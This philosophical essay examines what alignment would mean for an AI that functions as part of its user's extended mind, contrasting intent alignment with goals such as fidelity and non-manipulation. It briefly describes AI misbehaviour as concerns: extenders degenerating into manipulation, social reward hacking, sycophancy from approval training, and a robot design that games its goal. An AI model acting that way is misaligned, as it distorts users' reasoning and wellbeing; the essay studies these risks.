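# What alignment would mean for an AI that functions as part of its user's mind

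## The extended mind and the conditions for being part of one

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people want them to. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) observed that work on the problem usually treats humans and AI as separate systems whose values and goals need aligning. That description fits some AI systems poorly. A writing assistant finishes its user's sentences. A chat assistant with a memory brings up what its user mentioned months ago and works it into advice, which the user may later repeat as their own opinion. If the user and the AI are coupled closely enough, it becomes hard to say where the user's thinking stops and the AI's contribution starts, and therefore what the AI should be aligned with.

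According to the extended mind thesis, a philosophical view dating from 1998, an AI could literally be part of its user's mind. A cognitive extension is a resource outside the brain that is a working part of a person's thinking, not just an aid to it. The standard example is a paper notebook.

### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Good players press the button partly to find out *whether* a shape fits, so pressing it replaces some of their mental rotation. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer, most people would call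 this rotation part of the player's thinking. The computer carries out the same computation as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers drew from this what later writers call the parity principle. If part of the world does something that we would unhesitatingly call thinking if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The person and the outside resource form a coupled system. Both parts drive behaviour in the moment, and removing the outside part lowers performance much as brain damage would.

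Clark and Chalmers extended that argument from processing to beliefs with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the fact to mind. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for her. Saying instead that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would add a clause about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, which they called "one step too many". They were proposing that the word "believe" ought to cover Otto because the wider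 notion explains more, rather than reporting how people use the word.

They also listed the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- **Constant availability.** The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** When he reads an entry he accepts it straight away.
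- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the last of these conditions, since a person can perhaps acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. A resource also doesn't have to meet the conditions perfectly. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, just as Inga cannot consult her memory when she is asleep or drunk. The word "belief" applies less and less as a case loses these features. In 1998, they thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

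### The coupling objection

The best-known reply comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that this shows anything about where his mind is. However closely a mathematician is coupled to a pencil, nobody thinks the pencil does any thinking. Showing that something coupled to a mind is also part of it requires a further premise about what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa's premise excludes notebooks, because they held that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while ink on paper has meaning only because people have agreed on how to read it.

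Robert Rupert, another critic, attacked the comparison with memory. Human memory has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as old material interfering with new. If psychology studies things that behave like human memory, Otto's notebook is a poor example. Rupert preferred a more modest hypothesis, embedded cognition, which holds that outside resources causally support and shape thinking while the mind stays inside the head. It accounts for the same behaviour without redrawing the boundary of the person.

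Clark and Chalmers had anticipated part of this. They called the differences between Otto and Inga shallow, and asked opponents to name one that matters to the role a belief plays. Whether the interference effects matter depends on how finely one describes that role. Otto and Inga match if the role is just to store an address and guide the walk, but not if it includes how recall works in the laboratory, and no experiment settles which description is right. Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, raised the same question about bodily gestures, asking whether the whole coupled system realises the thought or only the neural part does.

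The thesis has also not changed research methods as significantly as its inventors said it would. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that very few people now model a person's notebook as an extension of their mind.

Little of this needs to be settled for alignment, because the practical questions remain even if "part of the mind" means only "tightly coupled to it". A defender of embedded cognition still has to ask whether an assistant's suggestions follow from the user's own reasons, and what the user can do once the assistant is gone. Constant, trusted influence can distort a person's thinking whether or not its source is part of their mind. The literal reading adds moral weight. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much as interfering with their person, and Hernández-Orallo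 and Vold concluded that nobody should tamper with an extended mind without permission or remove part of it because its owner can no longer pay. Someone who rejects the thesis can argue for similar protections, but must base the argument on dependence and harm.

### Integration as a matter of degree

A second wave of theorists stopped looking for a line between tools that are part of the mind and tools that are not. In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, Heersmink (2014) argues that the parity principle is wrong to focus on how closely a tool resembles the brain, because people mostly use tools for things brains do badly. A word processor is useful because it differs from memory, letting a writer hold and rearrange far more text than anyone could in their head. Heersmink therefore asks how closely the tool and person are integrated, and describes eight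 dimensions along which that integration can be loose or tight.

| Dimension | What varies | Otto and his notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information runs one way, both ways, or in cycles where each step builds on the last; also how fast it runs | Both ways: he writes, and later he reads |
| Reliability | How dependably the person can get at the information | High; the notebook goes where he goes |
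| Durability | How long and how often the two work together | A lasting relationship |
| Trust | Whether the person takes the information as true, with or without checking | Implicit, since he wrote it himself |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention the handling takes | He looks things up without thinking about how |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the content | High; the entries are his own |
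| Individualization | How closely the tool fits one person | Of use to Otto alone |
| Transformation | How far use has changed the person's brain and skills, or the tool | His habits have formed around it |

Systems that score high on every dimension are clear cases of extension, and systems that score low on all of them are clear cases of embedding. There is a large region in between where the question may have no definite answer, and a user and a tool can move through it as the user goes from newcomer to expert. Heersmink refused to rank the dimensions, though the philosopher Robert Clowes had proposed that trust and transparency matter most for external memory. That proposal is hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether the tool should drop out of the user's attention at all.

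The framework describes how a tool relates to its user without deciding whether the tool is part of the user's mind. That is more useful here, because describing an AI tool as highly individualized but barely reliable is more informative than a yes or no.

### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold brought these ideas to AI. They define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a thinker in a way that enables or improves cognition. When the extender is absent, "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost". This condition rules out learning, because a lesson stays with the learner after the teacher leaves. The phrase "more than" covers atrophy, where a person without the tool ends up worse than they were before they had it. The definition also excludes drugs that sharpen the mind, since they act on the brain and add nothing beyond it.

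Their notation distinguishes arrangements that people usually group together as "using AI". A is the person and E is the AI. A[E] is the person extended by the AI, one thinker with an added part. A + E is the two working side by side as a collective. A ← E is the AI doing the job in the person's place. A[∅] is the extended person after the AI is taken away, and they point out that this person becomes unsafe when their skills have declined.

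Translation illustrates the differences. Someone who feeds a whole novel to a machine translator and accepts the output has outsourced the task, and if the machine permanently replaces the translator, that is A ← E. Someone who studies the output and learns elegant turns of phrase has internalised a skill and no longer needs the machine for it. Extension lies between the two. The person works with the machine every day, learns where it fails, gives it the easy passages, keeps the ones it would get wrong and corrects sentences that make no sense. This person's way of translating has adapted to the tool. By contrast, if a translator and a machine split the chapters of a book and each worked as before, that would be A + E.

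Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected the extended translator, given a little knowledge of both languages, to do much better than either the person or the machine alone, but they offered this as an illustration and did not test it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which naive combinations of people and AI often do worse than the stronger partner alone. A[E] therefore describes a way of working, whether or not it works well. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also held that E must lack autonomy, since otherwise the arrangement is a collaboration. Today's trained models do not clearly meet that requirement.

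### An assistant with a memory

Clark has since applied the thesis to chatbots. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argued that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. As *Doom Researching* (2026) presents his argument, AI systems can in principle be components of an extended mind if people practise what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, meaning habits that keep the thinking they hand over from degrading the rest of their thinking. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark said that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows, and that more personalised AI will make this routine. These conditions are substantial, and his argument leaves open whether any particular assistant meets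 them.

Some general chat assistants on phones keep notes from earlier conversations and draw on them when they answer. Such an assistant gives its user both stored material, such as the name of the user's doctor, and newly written text, such as a view on whether to change doctors. The 1998 conditions treat the two quite differently.

The AI meets the condition of *easy access*. Typing a question is slower than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers consider the case of a woman called Lucy, whose biological memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and judge that she still has beliefs.

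*Constant availability* depends on the user's habits. Someone who seldom makes a plan without the assistant meets the condition about as well as Otto does, but someone who opens it twice a week does not. Outages matter less than one might expect, because the condition allows for interruptions such as sleep and drink, although New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. Heavy users can meet the condition even if they could have managed alone. *ChatGPT, extended* (2025) describes an Inga who remembers the address but uses a notebook anyway, and Smart, Clowes and Clark saw no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's.

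Smart and colleagues were mainly asking whether a language model could itself have an extended mind if it drew on a database of Clark's writings, but their paper also raises a complication for assistants with memories. Otto decides when to open his notebook, but in the system they built, a separate program fetched the passages and the model merely received them. Largely for that reason, the lead author concluded that the model was not extended, though not all three agreed. An assistant that brings up an old remark unasked likewise does the fetching for its user. Smart and colleagues allowed that a helper who anticipates what Otto needs might still count as part of his extended memory, so unprompted retrieval weakens the case for counting an assistant's memory as part of the user's mind but does not rule it out.

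*Automatic endorsement* is the disputed condition. Language models make confident mistakes, and Margondai and colleagues conclude that a person who uses one well will check its output, so that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". The condition then has the perverse result that a model extends the mind of a careless user but is only a tool for a careful one. However, a user can reasonably accept the doctor's name without checking while doubting the assistant's advice, so stored notes may meet the condition even if newly generated text does not. More importantly, Clark and Chalmers set these conditions for *beliefs*. They did not require endorsement of the Tetris button, which extends a process. An assistant that helps someone work through a decision could be part of that process even if the person questions every sentence, and the looser definition of an AI extender allows for this.

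Newly generated text fails the past endorsement condition because the user has never seen it before. The stored notes come closer, since they derive from things the user said, but software usually chose what to keep and how to word it. Notes that the user has read through and corrected meet the condition nearly as well as Otto's notebook does.

One could drop this condition, as Clark and Chalmers were half inclined to do, but then a user who trusts the assistant enough might already believe whatever it would answer if asked. Clark and Chalmers raised the same puzzle about a page that lies open in front of someone who hasn't read it yet, and declined to resolve it. The puzzle hardly arises for Otto, because he wrote the entries himself, but it applies to most of what a user receives from an assistant that composes its answers on demand.

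## Intent alignment and the goals proposed to replace it

An assistant that composes its answers on demand needs some standard of good behaviour, whether or not it counts as part of its user's mind. One influential standard is intent alignment, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". His usual example of misalignment is an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, when humanity wants to flourish.

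The definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest for an employer. If the assistant buys apples because they think the employer likes apples, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because they were trying to do what the employer wanted. An aligned AI would also try to find out what its user wants, and would decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

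Users also want some things that they don't want *the AI* to bring about. A shop owner may badly want her father to see a doctor but not want her accountant to arrange it.

This picture assumes that the user's wants exist apart from the AI, which can discover them and then serve them or not. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) observes that alignment research has usually treated human goals as stable, settled in advance and independent of people's dealings with the AI, because this makes the problem tractable. Christiano's wording doesn't strictly require this assumption, and he has called the phrase about what the user wants even more problematic than the word "trying". But if the AI helped to produce a want, it is less reassuring that the AI serves it.

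Intent alignment also assumes that the AI is a separate agent that can try to do things. Otto's notebook doesn't try to do anything. If an AI really is the E in A[E], asking whether it is trying to do what A wants is a bit like asking whether A's memory is trying to do what A wants.

### Proposals to align the pair

In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and Vold listed value alignment among the issues that people would have to reconsider for AI extenders. They did not redefine it, but they recommended changing what developers aim at and what regulators test. They said developers should know whether they are building an autonomous system, a decoupled one or one meant for full coupling, and should design an extender around what the person and the tool will be able to do together. Certifiers should look especially at what happens to users when the extender changes or stops working. Hernández-Orallo and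 Vold also warned that extenders that monitor their users to find whatever intervention most improves some measure of cognitive enhancement could degenerate into sophisticated manipulation. Such a system might still be pursuing the improvement its user bought it for.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, go further and propose aligning the coupled human–AI system. They argue that recommenders and assistants filter what people see and frame their options before anyone starts to deliberate. They adopt the name System 0 for this layer, by analogy with psychology's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Even when a user reviews an AI's answer carefully, the AI may have already steered their attention, so external constraints and human supervision will miss some of what goes wrong. They conclude that misalignment becomes "a property of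 the human–AI system as a whole".

Their alternative is *cognitive co-regulation*, in which the person and the AI shape and constrain each other's thinking. The person keeps the setting of goals, value judgements and the interpretation of context, while the AI finds patterns and combines information quickly. Several design principles follow from this:

- The system should justify its claims, signal its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.
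- It should show where information came from, where it can, and let users compare sources.
- It should prompt users to verify when the stakes are high.
- It should let users see what the AI is attending to.

Gutoreva and colleagues worry about people handing over evaluation without any new practice to take its place. They don't see losing skills as the danger in itself, since people have handed other mental work to writing and arithmetic throughout history.

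A developer who had never heard of the extended mind could adopt all of these principles, but the proposed measurements are more distinctive. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two ways to measure the coupling between a person and an AI. One is the mutual information between their decisions over repeated use, which is how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. The other is how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Either measure could show how tight the coupling is, but not whether it is good, because a user who accepts every suggestion would score about the same as a user whose AI has learned their standards perfectly.

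They admit that nobody has directly validated the framework and that turning co-regulation into measurable variables is an open challenge. Continuous two-way integration may occur only with sustained use, or only for some tasks and people. Claims about chatbots may not apply to AI agents that work for long stretches, and the underlying ideas of selfhood come mostly from Western societies. These limits are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that designers can already specify co-regulation in terms of measurable outcomes.

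The central idea is also ambiguous. Gutoreva and colleagues call the AI part of the self, but they describe "heterogeneous cognitive agents" that constrain each other, and they distinguish this from extended cognition. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, it looks more like A + E than A[E]. The case for studying the partners as a unit is easier to accept than the case for merging them, but it gives less reason to drop a standard written for separate agents.

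Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, is more worried about control. Oliveira recalls an experiment in which an AI, asked to design a two-legged robot that could travel from one point to another, made the robot so tall that it could get there by falling over. An AI that interprets a goal in its own way could do more damage as part of someone's mind. The usual conditions for counting a resource as part of a mind don't specify who should keep checking that it still meets them. Oliveira therefore adds *maintainability*, which requires the person to keep re-evaluating the AI for as long as the two are coupled and to expel it if it fails. Oliveira also requires an off-switch before coupling begins, and generally advises delaying coupling until people understand AI better.

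Maintainability is in tension with the condition of automatic endorsement, but the two are compatible if the user trusts individual answers and audits the tool from time to time, much as people check a watch against a station clock. A harder problem is that the tool may have changed the judgement the user relies on to audit it. When a reviewer asked what would happen if the AI were doing the maintaining, Oliveira answered that the AI must stay hierarchically dependent on the human. This answer doesn't explain how a user could tell whether the AI still meets that requirement. Maintainability also works better as a supplement to ordinary alignment than as a substitute for it, because Oliveira keeps the evaluator separate from what is being evaluated.

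### Assistants as agents

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) rejects the idea that an assistant is merely a part of its user's mind. It defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf in line with the user's expectations. If a user wants a restaurant table, the assistant identifies what information is missing, asks about cuisine and timing, checks the calendar, searches the web and fills in the booking form. Gabriel and colleagues accept that such a system can supply its user with memory or planning. Unlike a notebook, however, it also has enough autonomy to act against the wishes of its user, its developer or society, which is why the question of alignment arises. Their argument requires only that assistants show goal-directed behaviour, and they don't claim that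 assistants have beliefs or desires.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold made lack of autonomy a condition of extension, while Gabriel and colleagues build autonomy into the definition of an assistant, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Both draw the line between extensions and assistants in about the same place, though they could still disagree about how to classify a given product. One product may even be both, if it suggests the next clause of a letter and later books a trip.

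### The relabelling argument

The goals proposed for an AI that is part of a mind come down to four, which can be called the *extension goals*:

- **Fidelity.** The AI's contribution follows from the user's own premises, standards and reasons.
- **Transparency-in-use.** The tool drops out of the user's attention, which stays on the task.
- **Non-manipulation.** The AI does not influence the user by getting around or exploiting their reasoning, though the exact definition is disputed.
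- **Retained ability.** The user can still manage when the AI is taken away.

These can conflict. A prompt to verify an answer may help the user stay capable, but it also pulls their attention onto the tool.

A sceptic can argue that the list is only intent alignment under new names:

1. People who think with an AI want it to be faithful to their reasoning, to stay out of the way, not to manipulate them and not to leave them helpless without it.
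2. An intent-aligned AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do.
3. So an intent-aligned AI is trying to meet the extension goals.
4. So the extension goals are part of the content of intent alignment, and don't compete with it.

I want my accountant to keep my affairs private, and nobody would call privacy an alternative to the accountant doing what I want.

The argument is good, but each step has a limit. Step 1 is a claim about what people want, and it will be false of some of them. Step 2 applies only to an AI that can try. If a simple autocomplete tool is not an agent, the people who built it have to do the trying. Step 3 establishes only that the AI is *trying* to be faithful, while fidelity depends on whether its contribution actually follows from the user's reasons. If the AI tries and fails, Christiano would class that as a lack of competence.

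### Wants that change with use

One reply is that coupling changes what the user wants, so those wants can't serve as the standard. Kirk and colleagues describe two effects of a continuing relationship with an AI. It shapes the user's preferences, which the AI is supposed to serve, and it shapes how the user perceives the AI's behaviour, which is the source of the feedback that is supposed to correct the AI.

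An AI could exploit this by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This could also happen unintentionally. Oliveira cites research suggesting that recommendation systems can shift people's taste in music even when they aren't programmed to do so. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses *value collapse*, in which a user drifts from a rich set of values towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. If intent alignment means satisfying whatever wants result from this process, an AI could achieve it perfectly by simplifying what its user wants. Non-manipulation and fidelity seem to add something because they restrict how those wants may change.

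The counter-reply is that alignment theorists have already stopped assuming that preferences are fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that preferences change as people learn, reflect, or adapt to what is available. People can also change them deliberately, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

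An AI could aim at what its user would prefer if better informed, which handles preference changes that come from learning. It doesn't help when the user's informed preferences drift or adapt to an addictive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. An AI that serves the user's current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways. An AI could also add up the preferences of the user's past, present and future selves, but then someone would have to decide how much each self counts.

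Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning an AI with the standards appropriate to its social role. For a general-purpose AI, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It lets the person's values grow through reflection and exploration without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this. The people who rate answers during training usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, rather than report what they would like to receive themselves.

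Kirk and colleagues similarly propose socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and the user influence each other. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives an example of how this might work. When a user expresses an interest in healthy living, the assistant asks what they care about, which may be vitality and enjoying exercise, instead of just maximising biomarkers.

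This work shows that alignment research can handle changing wants, at least in principle, but I think it does less for *intent* alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards for each role, and those standards may differ from what a particular user wants. Someone who prefers Christiano's definition could reply that people also have wants about how their wants should change, and that an AI trying to do what they want would respect those too. But coupling can alter these higher-order wants as well, so the defender has to say whether the earlier or the later user's wants count. Formal models of changing preferences make this difficulty precise.

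The other side could also appeal to roles. Being an assistant and being part of a mind may be different roles. If so, the extension goals could simply be the standards for being part of a mind.

### How the advice comes about

Suppose two assistants help a tenant choose a flat, and both recommend the one where she will be happiest. One works from her own list, which includes a short commute, a quiet street and a limit on the rent. The other notices that she worries about being left out, and mentions that everyone like her is moving to that area. She gets the flat she wanted either way, so a standard based only on that outcome would rate the two assistants the same. The extension goals distinguish between them because they govern how an assistant helps her choose.

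This reply relies on too narrow a view of intent alignment. A user's intent includes how she wants the AI to do a task, and the tenant presumably doesn't want anyone to play on her insecurities.

Some evidence suggests that people do have wants of this kind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared advisors whose decisions matched the participants' own with advisors whose reasoning matched. Participants reading advice more often chose the advisor with matching reasoning, but they did not keep that preference when considering the same advisors for roles with more autonomy. Those roles also involved different tasks, so autonomy may not fully explain the change.

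The result supports the relabelling argument in the case that matters most here, when someone uses an AI to think something through. It also shows that, under this argument, fidelity depends on users caring about the AI's reasons. If they stop caring once they delegate, intent alignment no longer requires the AI's reasons to match theirs. A supporter of the extension goals could accept this for delegated errands, but not for thinking that is supposed to be the user's own.

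Unnoticed influence is harder for the sceptic to handle, because the tenant may never have formed a want about a tactic she didn't detect. The sceptic can appeal to what the tenant would object to if she knew. This seems reasonable, since Christiano's assistant constantly has to guess at unspoken wants, but it changes the standard from what the tenant wants to what she would want if she knew about the tactic.

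### Failures that belong to the pair

Suppose a user and an AI have 100 questions to answer. The AI would get 50 of them right, and the user would get the other 50 right. A user who always knew when to defer would score 100. A user who hands over 50 questions at random can expect 25 correct answers from the AI and 25 of their own, which is no better than either would do alone. The user is delegating as often as they should and the AI is answering as well as it can, so if neither can tell what the other knows, it is hard to say which of them is at fault.

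Gutoreva and colleagues cite a decision-theoretic framework that separates the two kinds of error. *Reliance loss* comes from delegating too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from failing to pick out the cases where the AI would do better. In the example, all of the loss is discrimination loss.

Other failures of the pair develop slowly. Kirk and colleagues use the term *social reward hacking* for an AI's use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. They suggest it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes the delusions in what people call AI psychosis as distributed across the person and the AI. It treats AI extenders as cases of distributed cognition, so a person can accept that failures belong to the pair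 without accepting the extended mind thesis.

Alignment theory already accounts for failures that are nobody's fault. Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society. Most of the failures they list favour one party at another's expense, such as the developer at the user's. They also call an AI misaligned *simpliciter* when the harm benefits nobody, and one of their examples is long-term cognitive deskilling. The sceptic can also say that if an intent-aligned AI noticed that the pair was failing, it would try to correct the problem, because the user wouldn't want the failure to continue.

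However, the AI might not notice. It would then be aligned by Christiano's definition, but not competent enough. Some of his critics objected to this division because it excludes problems such as protecting people's values from manipulation from "alignment" and makes them sound less important. Christiano replied that he wanted to discuss the problems separately, and that it wasn't obvious that alignment should have the higher priority.

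Testing the AI alone will not reveal discrimination loss, whatever label is used. Margondai and colleagues argue that the practical questions are how coupling affects the person when unaided and what the coupled system achieves, and answering them requires studying people as well as models. Supporters of intent alignment can accept this without changing their definition of alignment.

### A user who asks for flattery

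A man has written a business plan and asks his assistant to tell him it is brilliant. If he knows the plan is rough and wants encouragement before a long night of revising it, praise gives him what he wants. The extension goals also allow praise here, because he isn't treating it as a verdict and it doesn't bypass his reasoning. If he is actually trying to decide whether to invest his savings, an intent-aligned assistant should work that out and give him an honest assessment, as fidelity also requires.

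The standards lead to different conclusions when he makes the instruction permanent. He tells the assistant always to praise his work, and would repeat the instruction if asked. After some months, the praise has become part of how he judges his own ability. Kirk and colleagues cite research finding that flattery can bias strategic decisions. He surely wants to keep his savings, but what he wants *the AI to do* is praise him, so on a literal reading intent alignment favours continuing the praise. Fidelity does not, as long as he still holds the standards that would lead him to call the same plan weak if a friend had written it.

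This doesn't settle whether the assistant should refuse. If it is part of his mind, the arrangement resembles self-deception, and people are generally free to deceive themselves. The ideal of a good assistant is a somewhat clearer guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, so a good assistant would probably tell him about the plan's problems and let him decide.

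Earlier flattery may also have shaped his request. Kirk and colleagues note that training models to maximise approval can make them sycophantic as a by-product. If months of flattery he never asked for led him to want more of it, the sceptic can't treat the assistant as merely serving a want that arose independently of it.

### A user who asks for answers so as not to think

An analyst asks for the figure to put in a report and says she doesn't want the reasoning because she would rather not think about it. An intent-aligned assistant gives her the figure. An assistant built around the extension goals would mostly do the same, because the figure can follow from her own data and methods, nobody has manipulated her, and a quick answer keeps the tool out of her way. Of those goals, only retained ability gives the assistant a reason to hesitate.

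*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who articulated their reasoning to an AI performed better without it, while those who more often asked directly for the next best move performed worse. The assistants largely followed the user's lead, responding more like a tutor when users thought aloud and giving solutions when users asked for them. These are correlations, and people already good at a task may find it easier to explain their thinking. The paper recommends experiments that get users to think aloud more and then test whether their unassisted performance improves.

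Kirk and colleagues treat cases like this as a conflict between a person's present and future selves. One option they discuss is friction by design, which puts small barriers in the way of AI help so that people don't lose their abilities. Whether the analyst should face such barriers seems to depend on what she wants from her work. If she is a trainee who hopes to do this analysis alone next year, her request conflicts with something else she wants, and an intent-aligned assistant might reasonably point that out. If she is about to retire and will never see this kind of report again, friction would only irritate her. Retained ability is most plausible as a goal when it covers only the abilities a person has reason to keep, but that restriction brings the goal much closer to what she wants, as one would expect from the relabelling argument.

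A supporter of the extension goals could instead say that the goals don't apply to her. She has outsourced the task (A ← E), so there is no extended thinking for the AI to be faithful to. This reply avoids forcing effort on people who don't want it, but it exempts the users who have delegated the most. Gutoreva and colleagues would reject the exemption, because unstructured delegation like hers is the main risk they want designers to prevent.

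## Fidelity to the user's own reasoning

Fidelity ties an AI to its user's own reasoning, but people often draw conclusions that their own premises rule out, and hold standards that they would give up if they thought about them for longer. So a faithful AI needs a more exact target, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Current reasoning:** how the user reasons now, mistakes included.
- **Corrected reasoning:** how the user would reason from the same premises with their slips corrected.
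- **Idealised reasoning:** how the user would reason after ideal reflection, with all the relevant information and unlimited time.

### One positive test, three answers

Suppose 1% of the women in a group have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy women. A woman from this group tests positive and concludes that she has a 90% chance of being ill.

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, work through the same figures for mammograms. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. That makes 98 positive results, only 9 of which come from women who are ill. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

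P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

The patient has confused the chance of testing positive if she is ill with the chance of being ill if she tests positive. Specialists do this too. When Gigerenzer (2011) asked 160 gynaecologists for the chance of illness after a positive result, 60% of them put it at 80% to 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%.

An AI that is faithful to her *current reasoning* tells her 90%. If she asks for help with a message to her sister, it writes that she is almost certainly ill. This repeats her mistake and makes it look as if a second party had reached the same conclusion. Copying is a bad aim for an AI that helps her think, though it is sometimes the right one, as with a decoder that guesses which word a paralysed person is trying to say.

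An AI that is faithful to her *corrected reasoning* tells her the answer is about 9% and shows her the count, which uses only numbers that came from her. If she believed that her family history had already put her risk at 10%, the same calculation would give 53%, and the AI should tell her that instead.

An AI that is faithful to her *idealised reasoning* also tells her 9%. The difference appears when she asks whether to have a biopsy. The AI has to estimate what she would decide if she knew everything relevant about biopsies and had thought through how much she minds risk, pain and waiting. If it tells her that she would choose to wait, she can't check this, because she hasn't done that thinking. The AI could easily substitute its own judgment about biopsies, and she would take it for her own considered view.

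There is also no agreed procedure for ideal reflection. A user might become keen to intervene after a year among surgeons, but wary of it after a year among epidemiologists. Either year would make her better informed, and her present standards don't settle which should count. A version of her that knew everything might also think in terms she couldn't follow, and then it is unclear why its conclusions should have authority over her.

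### What counts as a slip

Corrected reasoning looks like the best of these targets, but it requires the AI to tell a user's slips from their opinions. Economists have argued over the same problem. Many treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what they would have chosen without those mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's psychology.

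They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the pricing is complicated. But they also describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, yet nothing shows which valuation is wrong.

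One reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that correction needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This applies to the patient, because her 90% doesn't fit her other figures. But she could also make the figures fit together by deciding that about 47% of the group have the disease. Her 90% counts as the mistake because she took the other three figures as given and tried to work out the answer from them.

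Even then, an apparent slip may come from an unstated premise. A doctor who mostly sees women with symptoms may be assuming a prevalence much higher than 1%. An AI that aims at corrected reasoning therefore has to ask about missing premises before it corrects anyone, at least when the stakes are high.

### Approval-directed agents and HCH

Two proposals by Paul Christiano come close to turning fidelity into a design. He offered the *approval-directed agent* as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. If such an agent were choosing a reply to the patient, it would work like this:

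1. For each possible reply, it predicts how highly she would rate that reply after considering it at length.
2. It gives the reply with the highest predicted rating.

A goal-directed AI would instead look for the reply with the best consequences, and might choose one she would reject. In chess, the approval-directed agent plays the moves its user considers good, even if it could find better ones, so the user's ability limits how well it plays.

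Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* puts this more formally. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which its operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". The choice among the three targets depends on how much reflection is allowed. With none, the patient approves of the reply that gives 90%. With a few hours to work it out, she may well approve of the one that gives 9%. If she has unlimited time, the agent must again guess at her idealised reasoning. Christiano favoured a few hours, since short reflection is easier to predict and less likely to change what the person cares about.

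An agent that maximises approval might also find replies that the user would rate highly only because she misunderstood them. Christiano proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it performs a calculation because she would approve of its doing so. That is much closer to fidelity, because it covers how the AI reaches its reply as well as the reply. Approval can't guide every internal step, though, since nobody has opinions about how a processor moves data.

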